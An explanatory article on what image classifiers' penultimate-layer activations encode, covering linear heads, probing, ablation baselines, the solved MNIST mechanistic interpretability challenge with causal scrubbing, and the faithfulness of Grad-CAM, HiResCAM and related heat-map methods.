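# What a trained image classifier's internal activations encode, and what they reveal about its predictions

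## The last hidden layer and how it becomes a prediction

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass the picture through a series of layers. Each layer does simple arithmetic using weights, which are constants learned from labelled examples. The last hidden layer, or penultimate layer, produces a list of numbers called the feature vector, and a single linear step turns this vector into a score for each class. The scores depend on the picture only through this vector, so researchers often study it to find out what a classifier has learned.

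Some researchers inspect a network to debug it. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, treat the network as a feature extractor with a linear decision layer on top, and check that layer for behaviour its designers did not expect. Another purpose is auditing. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) describes a pneumonia detector that did badly at new hospitals because it had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from. The network used the hospital as evidence, although it was a spurious feature, meaning that it accompanied the disease in the training data without being part of it. A test set with the same coincidence will not expose the fault. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) points out that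 clinicians, patients and regulators all have a stake in knowing what information a medical prediction is based on. Anyone who acts on a classifier's output would also like a warning when it is likely to be wrong, since classifiers often fail with high confidence.

### From pixels to the feature vector

A colour picture is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional neural network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across it. At each position, the network multiplies the kernel's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products, as Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues explain in *Convolutional neural networks* (2018), an introduction for radiologists. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the picture matches the kernel's pattern. One kernel may respond to horizontal edges and another to vertical ones. The network then applies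 a nonlinear function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The next layer applies its own kernels to these maps, so later kernels can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. Training sets the kernels' weights by adjusting them in small steps that reduce the mismatch between the network's predictions and the labels.

For example, ResNet-50, a 50-layer network introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), takes a crop of 224 × 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. The first layer applies 64 kernels and produces 64 maps of 112 × 112 positions. Later layers shrink the maps in stages to 7 × 7, while the number of maps grows to 2,048. Global average pooling then replaces each map with the average of its 49 entries. These 2,048 averages form the feature vector. Each entry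 in the vector is a unit (or neuron), and its value for a given picture is its activation.

Averaging throws away position. A unit can reach 1.0 because its map is 1.0 everywhere, or because the map has a single 49 in one corner and zeros elsewhere, and nothing after the pooling step can tell these cases apart. (Weighting the maps before the average, position by position, gives the heat maps called class activation maps.)

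The pooling step comes from *Network In Network* (2013), whose design had one map per class in the last layer and computed the final probabilities directly from the maps' averages. ResNet-50 has 2,048 units and was trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. None of these units is assigned to a class in advance, so a further layer has to combine them.

### The linear step

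That further layer is the head. It holds one weight for every pair of unit and class, about two million in ResNet-50, and one constant per class, the bias. The raw score of class k, its logit, is

zₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼ aⱼ + bₖ

where aⱼ is the activation of unit j, wₖⱼ is the weight of unit j for class k, and bₖ is the bias. Each product wₖⱼaⱼ is the contribution of unit j to class k. In ResNet-50 the ReLU keeps activations from falling below zero, so the weight alone fixes whether a unit raises or lowers a class's score, and the picture fixes by how much.

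A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

The probabilities are positive and sum to 1. They depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

Take a toy network with three units, two classes and no biases.

| Unit | Activation | Cat weight | Dog weight | Contribution to cat | Contribution to dog | Cat minus dog |
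|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.2 | −0.25 | 0.60 | −0.85 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Logit | | | | 1.95 | 1.60 | 0.35 |

A lead of 0.35 gives cat a probability of about 59% and dog about 41%. Unit 1 raises the cat score by 1.20 more than it raises the dog score, and unit 2 reduces this lead by 0.85. How strongly a unit responds is a poor guide to its effect on the decision. Unit 3 is twice as active as unit 2, but it adds the same amount to both scores, so cat would still get 59% if unit 3's activation were 0 or 100.

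The answer also depends on which classes are compared. If we add a class "fox" with weights (0, 0, 2.0), its logit is 2.0, which beats cat. The third unit, which made no difference between cat and dog, now decides the prediction. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) saw the same effect in a real network in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*. They mapped which parts of an elephant photograph supported each of the top three classes, all of them elephants. The maps for the logits looked alike, but the maps for the softmax probabilities differed and showed that the ears separated the winning class from the other two. A logit measures the evidence for only one class, so explaining the network's choice requires explaining how that logit differs from the others.

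### Why the earlier layers resist the same treatment

Increasing unit j's activation by d changes logit k by exactly wₖⱼd, regardless of the image or the other units' activations. Logit k is exactly the sum of its bias and each unit's contribution, which is the unit's activation multiplied by its weight.

The earlier layers' computation can't be split in this way, because nonlinear steps make the effect of one unit depend on others. This is true even though every weight is available and a computer can reproduce every intermediate number. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, a − b). Raising a from 0 to 2 raises the later unit by 2 when b is 0, but has no effect when b is 3, so a has no fixed contribution. ResNet-50 applies dozens of such nonlinear steps in sequence.

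In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) approximated the contributions of units inside ResNet-50 with Integrated Gradients. This method moves from a baseline to the actual activations in small steps and adds up each unit's effect on the output along the way. Over the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, contributions were concentrated in fewer maps than activations were, at every layer they examined. A highly active unit could also push the output down, which its activation alone would not show.

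*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) presents a theoretical objection to relying on such estimates. It considers methods, such as Integrated Gradients, whose attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline and which treat a purely additive model one feature at a time. It proves that, for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, a user of these methods may do no better than random guessing at whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, because models with identical attributions can behave in opposite ways near the same example. The result does not apply to linear models such as the head. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeatedly changing the input and rerunning the model.

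Melander and colleagues ran the network after removing the 2% of maps that their method ranked highest for the class "black widow". Accuracy on that class fell sharply, while other classes were largely unaffected. This test supports a causal reading of their results more strongly than the attribution scores do.

The formula for the head gives each unit's exact contribution to a prediction, but it doesn't identify what the unit responds to. In the table above, unit 1 has a net effect of 1.20 in favour of cat, whether it responds to whiskers or to sofas.

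### Encoded, used, and computed how

A property of the picture is *encoded* if some decoder can recover it from the feature vector. The usual decoder is a linear probe, a new linear layer trained on the frozen features. A property is *used* if changing it inside the network changes the output. A property can easily be encoded without being used. Suppose unit 3 in the toy network is high for indoor photographs and low for outdoor ones. A probe would recover indoor versus outdoor perfectly, but the choice between cat and dog would not depend on it.

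The penultimate layer can encode a property that the prediction layer doesn't use, even when the prediction layer uses every unit. Glocker and colleagues give the example of coloured shapes described by two features. One weighted sum of the features separates the colours, and a different weighted sum separates the shapes. Both tasks need both features, yet shape is irrelevant to classifying colour. They conclude that finding a property in the penultimate layer is not sufficient evidence that the prediction layer uses it.

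Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested whether the activations that probes can read are also the ones that affect the prediction. They used a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. The network's answer comes from an additional classification token. They trained the network to count black shapes, from one to ten, until it made no errors, then copied activations from the run on one picture into the run on another to see whether the count changed. In the final layers, probes read the total count from the shapes' tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens did not change the answer. Probes did poorly on the same tokens in the middle layers, where copying a single token could change the answer from 1 to 2.

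The middle-layer result shows that a network may use information even when a probe fails to find it. The probe was probably looking for the wrong quantity. With three or four shapes in the picture, copied tokens pushed the answer towards the other picture's count without reliably reaching it, so the tokens probably carried something related to the total rather than the total itself. This result comes from one small network on synthetic pictures, but *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar split in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both text and images. The direction in its activations with the strongest effect on the output distinguished two kinds of task with only 54% accuracy, while randomly chosen directions averaged 82.5%.

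We can know what a feature encodes and whether the network uses it without knowing the *procedure* that produces it. For example, we may know that a unit detects cats and that the head relies on it, but not how fifty layers compute its activation from pixels. Huang and Chang could show where in their network the count mattered, but they describe their account of how the network moves it from the shapes to the classification token as preliminary. Recovering a procedure is usually harder than establishing encoding or use, and much practical work does without it.

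### Ablation, PCA and AUROC

Ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with another value and measures the change in the output, is the most direct test of whether a network uses that unit. Setting unit 1 of the toy network to zero lowers cat from 59% to 30%. The result depends on the replacement value, though. If unit 1 averages 1.5 over the training pictures, using that average instead leaves cat ahead with 51%. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the network and may not be neutral. The common alternatives, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines formally, are the unit's mean over many inputs and its value on another input drawn at random. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zero significantly less damaging than the mean in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small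 pictures in ten classes.

The measured effect of removing units also depends on whether accuracy is measured overall or for each class. According to *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing any single unit barely changes a network's overall accuracy. But removing the five most informative units for a class reduced accuracy on that class by about 28%, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%, while removing random sets of units made almost no difference.

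Principal component analysis (PCA) can summarise thousands of units at once. It treats each picture's feature vector as a point in a space with one axis per unit. It finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. If two hundred units tend to rise and fall together, PCA can replace them with roughly one number. However, it ranks directions by variation, not by effect on the output. Unit 3 in the toy network has no influence on cat versus dog, but it would dominate the first component if it varied more than the others.

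AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. It equals the chance that a random member of the positive group scores higher than a random member of the negative group, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three correct predictions have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The correct prediction scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, so the AUROC is 0.83.

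AUROC depends only on how a score ranks examples, so it can be high even when the score's face value is misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. Noise is an extreme example of an out-of-distribution image, a kind absent from the training data. The classifier gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%, even though the images contained no digits. Real digits mostly scored higher still, so the same probability separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC also ignores how rare the positive group is. On real digits, the classifier erred on only 1.7% of test images, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.97. Even so, flagging every answer below a confidence threshold high enough to catch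 most of the errors could also flag many correct answers. AUROC can be used in the same way to evaluate any other warning signal, including the feature norm, which is the length of the feature vector.

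## A digit classifier whose hidden labelling rule was recovered

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, posted a small trained network online and challenged readers to work out what it had learned. Casper had trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a secret rule he invented to put about half the images in class 1 and the rest in class 0. Solvers could download the network and the digits but not the labels. They had to supply the rule and explain how the network applied it. Casper gave four hints: there were two labels, the network got 95.58% of test images right, the rule fit in one sentence, and a certain picture of a handwritten 1 might help.

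The challenge tested mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the procedure a network uses. Casper complains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that much of this research relies on cherry-picked models and tasks. In this challenge, one person chose the task and another had to explain the network.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge that spring, and Heimersheim published the solution under the username StefanHex. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (StefanHex, 2023) describes a network with two convolutional layers that turn a digit into 400 numbers, followed by a penultimate layer of 200 units and a head with two outputs.

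### From 200 units to a rule

The solvers began with the head. With only two classes, the answer depends on a single quantity, the difference between the logits:

z₁ − z₀ = Σⱼ (w₁ⱼ − w₀ⱼ) aⱼ + (b₁ − b₀)

The network outputs 1 when this is positive. The 200 weight differences define a direction in the space of feature vectors, and the output depends only on how far a vector extends in that direction. The solvers multiplied these differences by the units' typical activations and found that every unit that mattered pushed towards class 1, which suggested that class 0 was the default when no units fired.

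Next they used PCA to plot the feature vectors in two dimensions, which captured about 90% of the variance. The points fell along two lines that met in a V. Images the network put in class 0 sat at the corner, and those it put in class 1 lay along the arms. The logit-difference direction ran vertically through the plot, so the head was in effect measuring how far an image lay from the corner. PCA can pick out variation the head ignores, but it probably worked here because the network had only one distinction to learn.

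To find out what the arms represented, the solvers generated input pictures that maximised chosen activations. The pictures for the arms and the PCA axes were hard to interpret at first. The pictures for individual units were clearer, and most resembled either a 1 or a 1 with light and dark swapped. Each arm relied mainly on one of these two kinds of unit. Optimised pictures are an unreliable guide to what a unit does, but the solvers used these to form a guess they could check.

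They found the clue image at the far end of the plot's right arm. The image at the far end of the left arm was an ordinary 0, which didn't help. But when they inverted the clue's brightness and ran the result through the network, its point lay in line with the left arm.

This left the exact rule. The solvers measured the similarity of two images by multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding up the products. After some trial and error, they took each image's similarity to the clue and subtracted its similarity to the inverted clue. Since the inverted clue is 1 minus the clue, the result is twice the score

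s = Σ image × (clue − 0.5)

where the sum runs over all pixels. Two thresholds on s then reproduce the network's answers. (One sentence of the published summary puts every image in class 0, which is a misprint. The formula gives the rule below.)

| Score s | Resembles | Number of images | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above −7,762 | The clue | About 17,000 | 1 |
| Between −17,305 and −7,762 | Neither | About 29,000 | 0 |
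| Below −17,305 | The inverted clue | About 14,000 | 1 |

This rule explains the V. Class 1 lies on both sides of class 0, so a linear head that received only s could not separate the classes with its single threshold. The layers before the head have to turn s into two values. In an idealised version, one unit computes max(0, s + 7,762) and another computes max(0, −17,305 − s). Images in the middle band give (0, 0), images resembling the clue lie along one axis, and images resembling the inverted clue lie along the other. The points form two straight arms that meet at (0, 0), and the head can separate the classes by checking whether the sum of the two values is above zero.

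Casper confirmed the solution, although the secret rule used a different formula. It gave class 1 to images at a small or large L1 distance from the clue (the sum of the absolute pixel-by-pixel differences in brightness) and class 0 to those at a medium distance. The two formulas are nearly equivalent. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the clue is purely black and white. A pixel of brightness x on the clue's stroke adds 1 − x to the distance and x/2 to s. A pixel of brightness x off the stroke adds x to the distance and −x/2 to s. The distance therefore equals a constant minus 2s. The real clue has some grey pixels, so this relation is approximate.

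The solvers' rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. The network's accuracy on test images was 95.58%, which is also how often Casper's own rule would agree with it, so a correct answer could hardly have scored much higher. But until Casper confirmed the rule, the solvers could only guess that the remaining disagreements were the network's mistakes rather than errors in their rule.

### Choosing a value that means "absent"

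A rule can predict a network's outputs without describing what happens inside it, so the solvers also intervened on the units. They sorted the 200 units into 48 that respond to the clue, 31 that respond to the inverted clue, and 121 that never fire.

They first tried setting a group's activations to zero, expecting this to represent the pattern's absence. But zeroing the inverted-1 units moved almost every image into class 1. On images without the pattern, the units' combined contribution to the logit difference was negative, so removing it raised the logit difference for all those images.

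Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the inverted-1 units contribute −3 on ordinary images and +4 on inverted-1 images, and that everything else adds 1. An ordinary image has a logit difference of −2, which means class 0. Zeroing the units raises it to +1, which means class 1. An inverted-1 image falls from +5 to +1 and stays in class 1. Someone who looked only at which answers changed would conclude that the units matter for ordinary images and not for inverted 1s, which is backwards. (It isn't clear where the negative baseline comes from. The published architecture has a ReLU after the 200 units, which should prevent negative activations, and all the units that matter push towards class 1.)

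The solvers then replaced each unit's activation with its lowest value in the dataset. Ablating either group now lowered the logit difference, as their explanation predicted. They also split the images by s into those more like the clue and those more like its inverse. On images more like the inverse, ablating the 31 inverted-1 units reduced accuracy to chance, 50%, while ablating the 48 clue units had almost no effect. On images more like the clue, the effects were reversed. Ablating both groups destroyed performance on all images.

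The network probably scored at chance without guessing. With the relevant units at their minimum, it would put every image in class 0, where roughly half of them belong.

The minimum is a good baseline for these units because their activations rise when a pattern is present, but it would be a bad one for a unit whose activation falls. The mean would have been a poor choice here because the average of points spread along a V lies between the arms, where there are no images. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects more generally to both zero and the mean, because either can put a network in a state it never reaches in normal use and removes variation that other parts may depend on. Redwood Research prefers the activation from a random input, which is realistic but carries no information about the current input.

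*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all these choices on a single scale, using a pair of inputs with opposite answers. At a dose of +1, a component keeps its own value. At −1, it takes its value from the opposite input, and at 0 it is set halfway between the two values. The dose from zero or mean ablation depends on the data and varies from input to input.

Suppose an inverted-1 unit has the value −1 on an ordinary image and 3 on an inverted 1. Setting it to zero moves it a quarter of the way towards "present" on the ordinary image, a dose of +0.5, and three-quarters of the way towards "absent" on the inverted 1, a dose of −0.5. The same ablation therefore adds a signal to one image and removes it from the other. In four language models, Ahmad and colleagues changed one or two important components and measured the contributions of later ones. For 68 of the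 81 later directions they tested, the contribution varied reliably and almost linearly with the dose. Two studies that ablate the same component with different baselines can therefore report different effects even if neither made a mistake.

Ablation can also do damage simply by disturbing the network. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested for this in several ImageNet classifiers by replacing the output of one block of layers with its mean, then making a second change of exactly the same size but with its entries shuffled. In the smallest MambaVision model, mean ablation reduced accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled changes reduced it by almost exactly the same amount. The damage there came mostly from disturbing the network at that point rather than from losing what the block had computed. In another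 network, DeiT-Small, the real ablation was up to 4.2 points worse than the shuffled one, so what the block had computed did matter. The MNIST solvers ran no such control, but they needed it less because their changes went straight into a linear head, where the effect can be calculated exactly. A similar experiment on the convolutional layers would need the control.

### Testing the whole explanation at once

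The ablations show that the network uses both groups of units, but not that those units carry only the information the solvers described. A clue unit might also respond to a digit's slant, for instance, and the head might use that.

Redwood Research designed causal scrubbing to test for such omissions. The researcher first states which parts of the network matter and what each one represents. An algorithm then replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the explanation is correct. The replacement activation comes from a random input if the part supposedly doesn't matter, or from another input with the same property if the part supposedly represents that property. In an example from *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), a component supposedly detects even numbers, so swapping in its activation from a different even number should leave the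 output unchanged. The algorithm makes all the replacements together, so a single score measures the whole explanation.

Heimersheim applied this to the 200 units as follows.

- Each of the 121 dead units took its value from a random image.
- If an image didn't resemble the clue, the clue units took their values from any other image that didn't resemble it either.
- If an image did resemble the clue, the clue units took their values from another image with nearly the same s.
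- The inverted-1 units followed the same two rules, with the inverted clue in place of the clue.

When every unit's activation was swapped in this way, 93 to 94% of the network's answers stayed the same. Heimersheim varied how closely the scores had to match, from 0.01% to 10%, and the figure fell below 93% only at tolerances above 1%. This tolerance is a change from Redwood Research's original method, which allows swaps only between inputs with exactly equal values and so cannot handle a continuous quantity like s.

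The result is strong, though less impressive than 94% sounds, because with two classes of nearly equal size, random answers would match the network about half the time. If random answers score 0% and perfect agreement scores 100%, 93 to 94% becomes 86 to 88%. Redwood Research's own explanations of a small model that checks whether brackets balance recovered 72 to 88% of its performance, depending on how specific they were. An explanation of how a small language model continues repeated text recovered 35% at first and 86% after revision. The comparison is rough because those scores measure loss rather than unchanged answers, but the MNIST explanation is at least in the upper part of that range.

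Causal scrubbing can also pass a false explanation. Suppose a model is given two random bits and should output whether they differ, but it always outputs the first bit, so it is right half the time. To test the false claim that only the second bit affects its output, scrubbing replaces the first bit at random. This corrects some answers and spoils just as many, so average accuracy stays at 50% and the claim passes. The MNIST test avoids this particular problem because it counted how many individual answers changed, so gains on some images couldn't hide losses on others.

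Correlated properties are a more serious worry here. Redwood Research warns that the method can't tell two properties apart if they nearly always occur together. The score s falls as the amount of bright ink away from the clue's stroke rises, so images with similar scores will often have similar amounts of that ink. The 31 "inverted-1" units might be better described as responding to a lot of ink away from the stroke. Real digits don't look like inverted 1s, and the most extreme example in the dataset was a 0, which has plenty of ink away from the centre. The scrubbing result would probably be much the same under either description.

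One of the method's developers later admitted in a comment to being confused about what its scores mean, and in particular about how high a score must be before an explanation is good enough to rely on. For the MNIST network, the 6% is most usefully read as only a rough estimate of how much of the network's behaviour depends on something the explanation leaves out.

### What made the rule recoverable

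Casper called the solution a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, but regretted giving the clue image, which let one person find the rule by experimenting with the model's inputs and outputs, without looking inside. Others who tried the challenges got stuck, and Casper was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the clue. Even so, the clue makes finding the rule weaker evidence for their methods. The ablations and the scrubbing test are better evidence, because they required looking inside the model.

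The two-class task also made the rule easier to recover, because one direction in the penultimate layer accounted for every decision. Networks that sort the same images into ten digits have been harder to explain. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that its team knew of no mechanistic account of how even very simple networks with a hidden layer do this, and that the hidden units looked inscrutable. The team decomposed the activations into recurring patterns, many of which resembled templates for different ways of writing a digit, but found no clear evidence that these were the network's real building blocks rather than clusters of similar images.

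Recovering the secret rule was also easier because it was simple and the network had learned something close to it. Casper's second challenge used a small transformer that took two whole numbers and gave a yes-or-no answer, with over 97% test accuracy. Its secret rule was a complicated mix of square roots, remainders and special cases. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out most of the mechanism but never found the rule, and they argued that recovering it from the network would be impractical. The network seemed to have learned to interpolate between nearby training examples instead. Casper accepted their analysis as a solution, with reservations. A researcher studying an ordinary classifier has no challenge author to ask, and may not know whether there is a simple rule to find.

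Even in the successful case, the explanation covers only the end of the computation, which is what the 200 units respond to and how the head combines them. It doesn't cover how the convolutional layers and the 80,000 weights leading into those units compute a digit's similarity to the clue. We therefore don't know whether the network approximates a pixel-by-pixel product, an L1 distance or some cruder measure that usually gives the same answer.

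Filling that gap could be much harder than finding the rule. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets a demanding standard for fully understanding a network, which is to estimate its accuracy by reasoning from its weights rather than simply running it on examples. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less understands by this standard has 32 parameters. ARC also put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list of ten. ARC worked out what several of its 16 hidden units compute, but most of the others had too many connections to untangle.

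## Heat maps that highlight regions the network cannot use

The head's formula gives the amount each unit adds to a logit, but not which part of the picture the evidence came from, because average pooling discards that information. The feature maps just before pooling still contain it, so researchers use them to draw a heat map over the picture, with the warmest colours where the network supposedly found its evidence. In medical imaging, such a map might reassure a radiologist that a model based its prediction on the right organ. Some heat maps break the logit down exactly, but others highlight parts of the picture that can't affect the output.

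### Weighting first and averaging second

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks that average each feature map and then apply one linear head, as ResNet-50 does. Write Aⱼ(p) for the value of feature map j at position p, and P for the number of positions. The activation of unit j is the average of its map, so the logit of class k is

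zₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼ · (1/P) Σₚ Aⱼ(p) + bₖ

The network averages first and weights second. Both steps are linear, so the opposite order gives the same result:

zₖ = (1/P) Σₚ [ Σⱼ wₖⱼ Aⱼ(p) ] + bₖ

The sum in square brackets has one value per position, and these values are the class activation map. Its average is exactly the logit, apart from the bias, which belongs to no position. (Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero, since it made almost no difference to accuracy.)

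Suppose the toy cat-and-dog network gets its three activations, 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, from feature maps of 2 × 2 positions.

| Position | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Cat map | Dog map | Cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | 1 | −0.8 | 2.6 | −3.4 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
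| Average | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.95 | 1.60 | 0.35 |

The top-left value of the cat map is 1.0 × 6 − 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.2. The averages in the bottom row are the logits from before.

The dog map is equally warm at the top left and the top right, although the network's best evidence for cat over dog is at the top left. This is the same problem as with single logits, but at each location in the picture. *CASE* (2025) reports that many methods in this family produce nearly identical maps for different classes. Subtracting one class's map from another's, as in the last column, removes the evidence they share. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves that a map computed for the softmax probability instead of the logit does this subtraction automatically, because it is a weighted sum of the differences between the chosen class's map and every other class's map. However,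 the weights shrink towards zero as the network grows confident. On a picture that ResNet-18 labelled "axolotl" with near certainty, the logit map highlighted the animal but the probability map did not.

### Gradients in place of weights

CAM needs one weight for each pair of feature map and class. Older designs such as VGG-16 don't have one, because they pass the last feature maps through several fully connected layers, with nonlinear steps in between. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the missing weight with an average gradient. The gradient ∂zₖ/∂Aⱼ(p) is the rate at which logit k changes when the value of map j at position p increases slightly. Grad-CAM averages these rates over the whole map to get a coefficient,

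αₖⱼ = (1/P) Σₚ ∂zₖ/∂Aⱼ(p)

and uses it where CAM uses the head's weight:

heat(p) = max(0, Σⱼ αₖⱼ Aⱼ(p))

Taking the maximum with zero removes positions that count against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues expected these positions to belong mostly to other objects. Any network with convolutional feature maps and a differentiable output has these gradients, so the method also works, without retraining, on networks that caption pictures or answer questions about them.

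In one case, Grad-CAM exposed a spurious feature. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 on pictures from a search engine to tell doctors from nurses, and it got only 82% right on a more balanced test set. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, keeping its size the same, and retrained the network, accuracy rose to 90%. That improvement is better evidence than the maps that the network had relied on gender, but the maps helped the researchers decide what to change.

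### One coefficient for a whole map

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, found a fault in Grad-CAM's averaging step. Suppose a network has a single feature map with the value 2 at all four positions, and its last layer gives the top two positions a weight of 1 and the bottom two a weight of 0. The logit is 4, and all of it comes from the top. Grad-CAM averages the four gradients to get 0.5, multiplies the whole map by that average, and shows equal heat everywhere. If the weights were 3 at the top and −1 at the bottom, Grad-CAM would still show equal heat everywhere, even though the bottom positions would lower the score.

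Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each value by its own gradient:

heat(p) = Σⱼ [∂zₖ/∂Aⱼ(p)] · Aⱼ(p)

In the example, this gives 2 at the top positions and 0 at the bottom ones, which matches how the network computed its answer. If only one linear layer follows the last feature maps, HiResCAM is always an exact breakdown of the logit, minus the bias. With more layers after the feature maps, neither method has this guarantee.

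People may well prefer the less accurate map. Draelos and Carin showed 42 crowd workers pairs of maps for 250 combinations of picture and class. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. But if a classifier recognises trains by their tracks, an accurate map should highlight the tracks and will overlap poorly with the train. Overlap measures how well a map locates objects, not how well it describes the network. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of the field, warns against confusing the two.

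In a model that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans, Draelos and Carin found cases where Grad-CAM highlighted the heart or the body wall for a lung finding. HiResCAM, applied to the same model and scan, highlighted the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map might reject a sound model.

### A network with its lower part walled off

Showing that a heat map is wrong is usually hard because nobody knows which pixels the network used. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, avoided this problem by building a network that could not use part of the picture. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, which left 14 × 14 feature maps. In the first fully connected layer, they set every weight attached to the bottom nine rows of those maps to zero, and they held these weights at zero while training the network on ImageNet.

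Although nine of the fourteen rows in the last feature map are blocked, the dead zone, where changing the pixels cannot alter the output, covers only the bottom 54 of the picture's 224 pixel rows, or 24%. Each position in the map depends on a wide patch of the picture, so the five remaining rows still receive information from the top 170 pixel rows. The right class is among the network's top five guesses 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the block. The drop is small, probably because ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject in the middle.

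Each test picture had one animal in the usable part and another of the same class in the dead zone. One set of 100 joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. An image generator produced the other 100, each showing one animal on top of another. Taimeskhanov and colleagues then scored each heat map by dividing the Euclidean norm of its dead-zone values (the square root of the sum of their squares) by the norm of the whole map. A correct map scores 0%, and a map with equal heat everywhere would score about 49%, because the dead zone covers 24% of the map and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49.

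| Method | What multiplies each feature map | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | One number, from the output when the map masks the picture | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | One number, the drop in score when the map is zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | One number, the average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | One number, an average gradient that favours active positions | 23.8 | 22.8 |
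| Grad-CAM++ | One number, from positive gradients and higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | One number, chosen to maximise the score of the masked picture | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | One number, from the maps' main direction of variation | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | A separate gradient at each position | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All seven failing methods multiply each feature map by a single coefficient. If the top of a map matters to the class, the coefficient is positive, and it applies to the bottom of the map too. An animal in the region the network cannot use still activates the feature maps, because the network blocks that region only after computing them, so the heat map highlights the animal too. Choosing the coefficient better doesn't fix this. Ablation-CAM chooses its coefficient by setting a whole map to zero and measuring the effect, which shows that the map matters but not which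 part of it does.

HiResCAM scores zero because the blocked weights make the gradient exactly zero in the bottom nine rows. But its map also leaves blank some regions the network can use. Once the map is enlarged, those nine rows cover 61% of the picture, and HiResCAM leaves all of it blank, although only 24% of the picture cannot affect the output. Pixels in the other 37% can affect it through the wide patches that feed the upper rows.

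### What the theorem covers

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that Grad-CAM has this fault in a simple network before any training. The network has one convolutional layer with V filters, then a ReLU, a max-pooling step (which keeps the largest value in each small block) and a single linear layer. The theorem requires that

- the pooled maps have an even number of rows, and the linear layer's weights for the lower half are all zero
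- the filter values and the remaining weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ²
- V is greater than 20.

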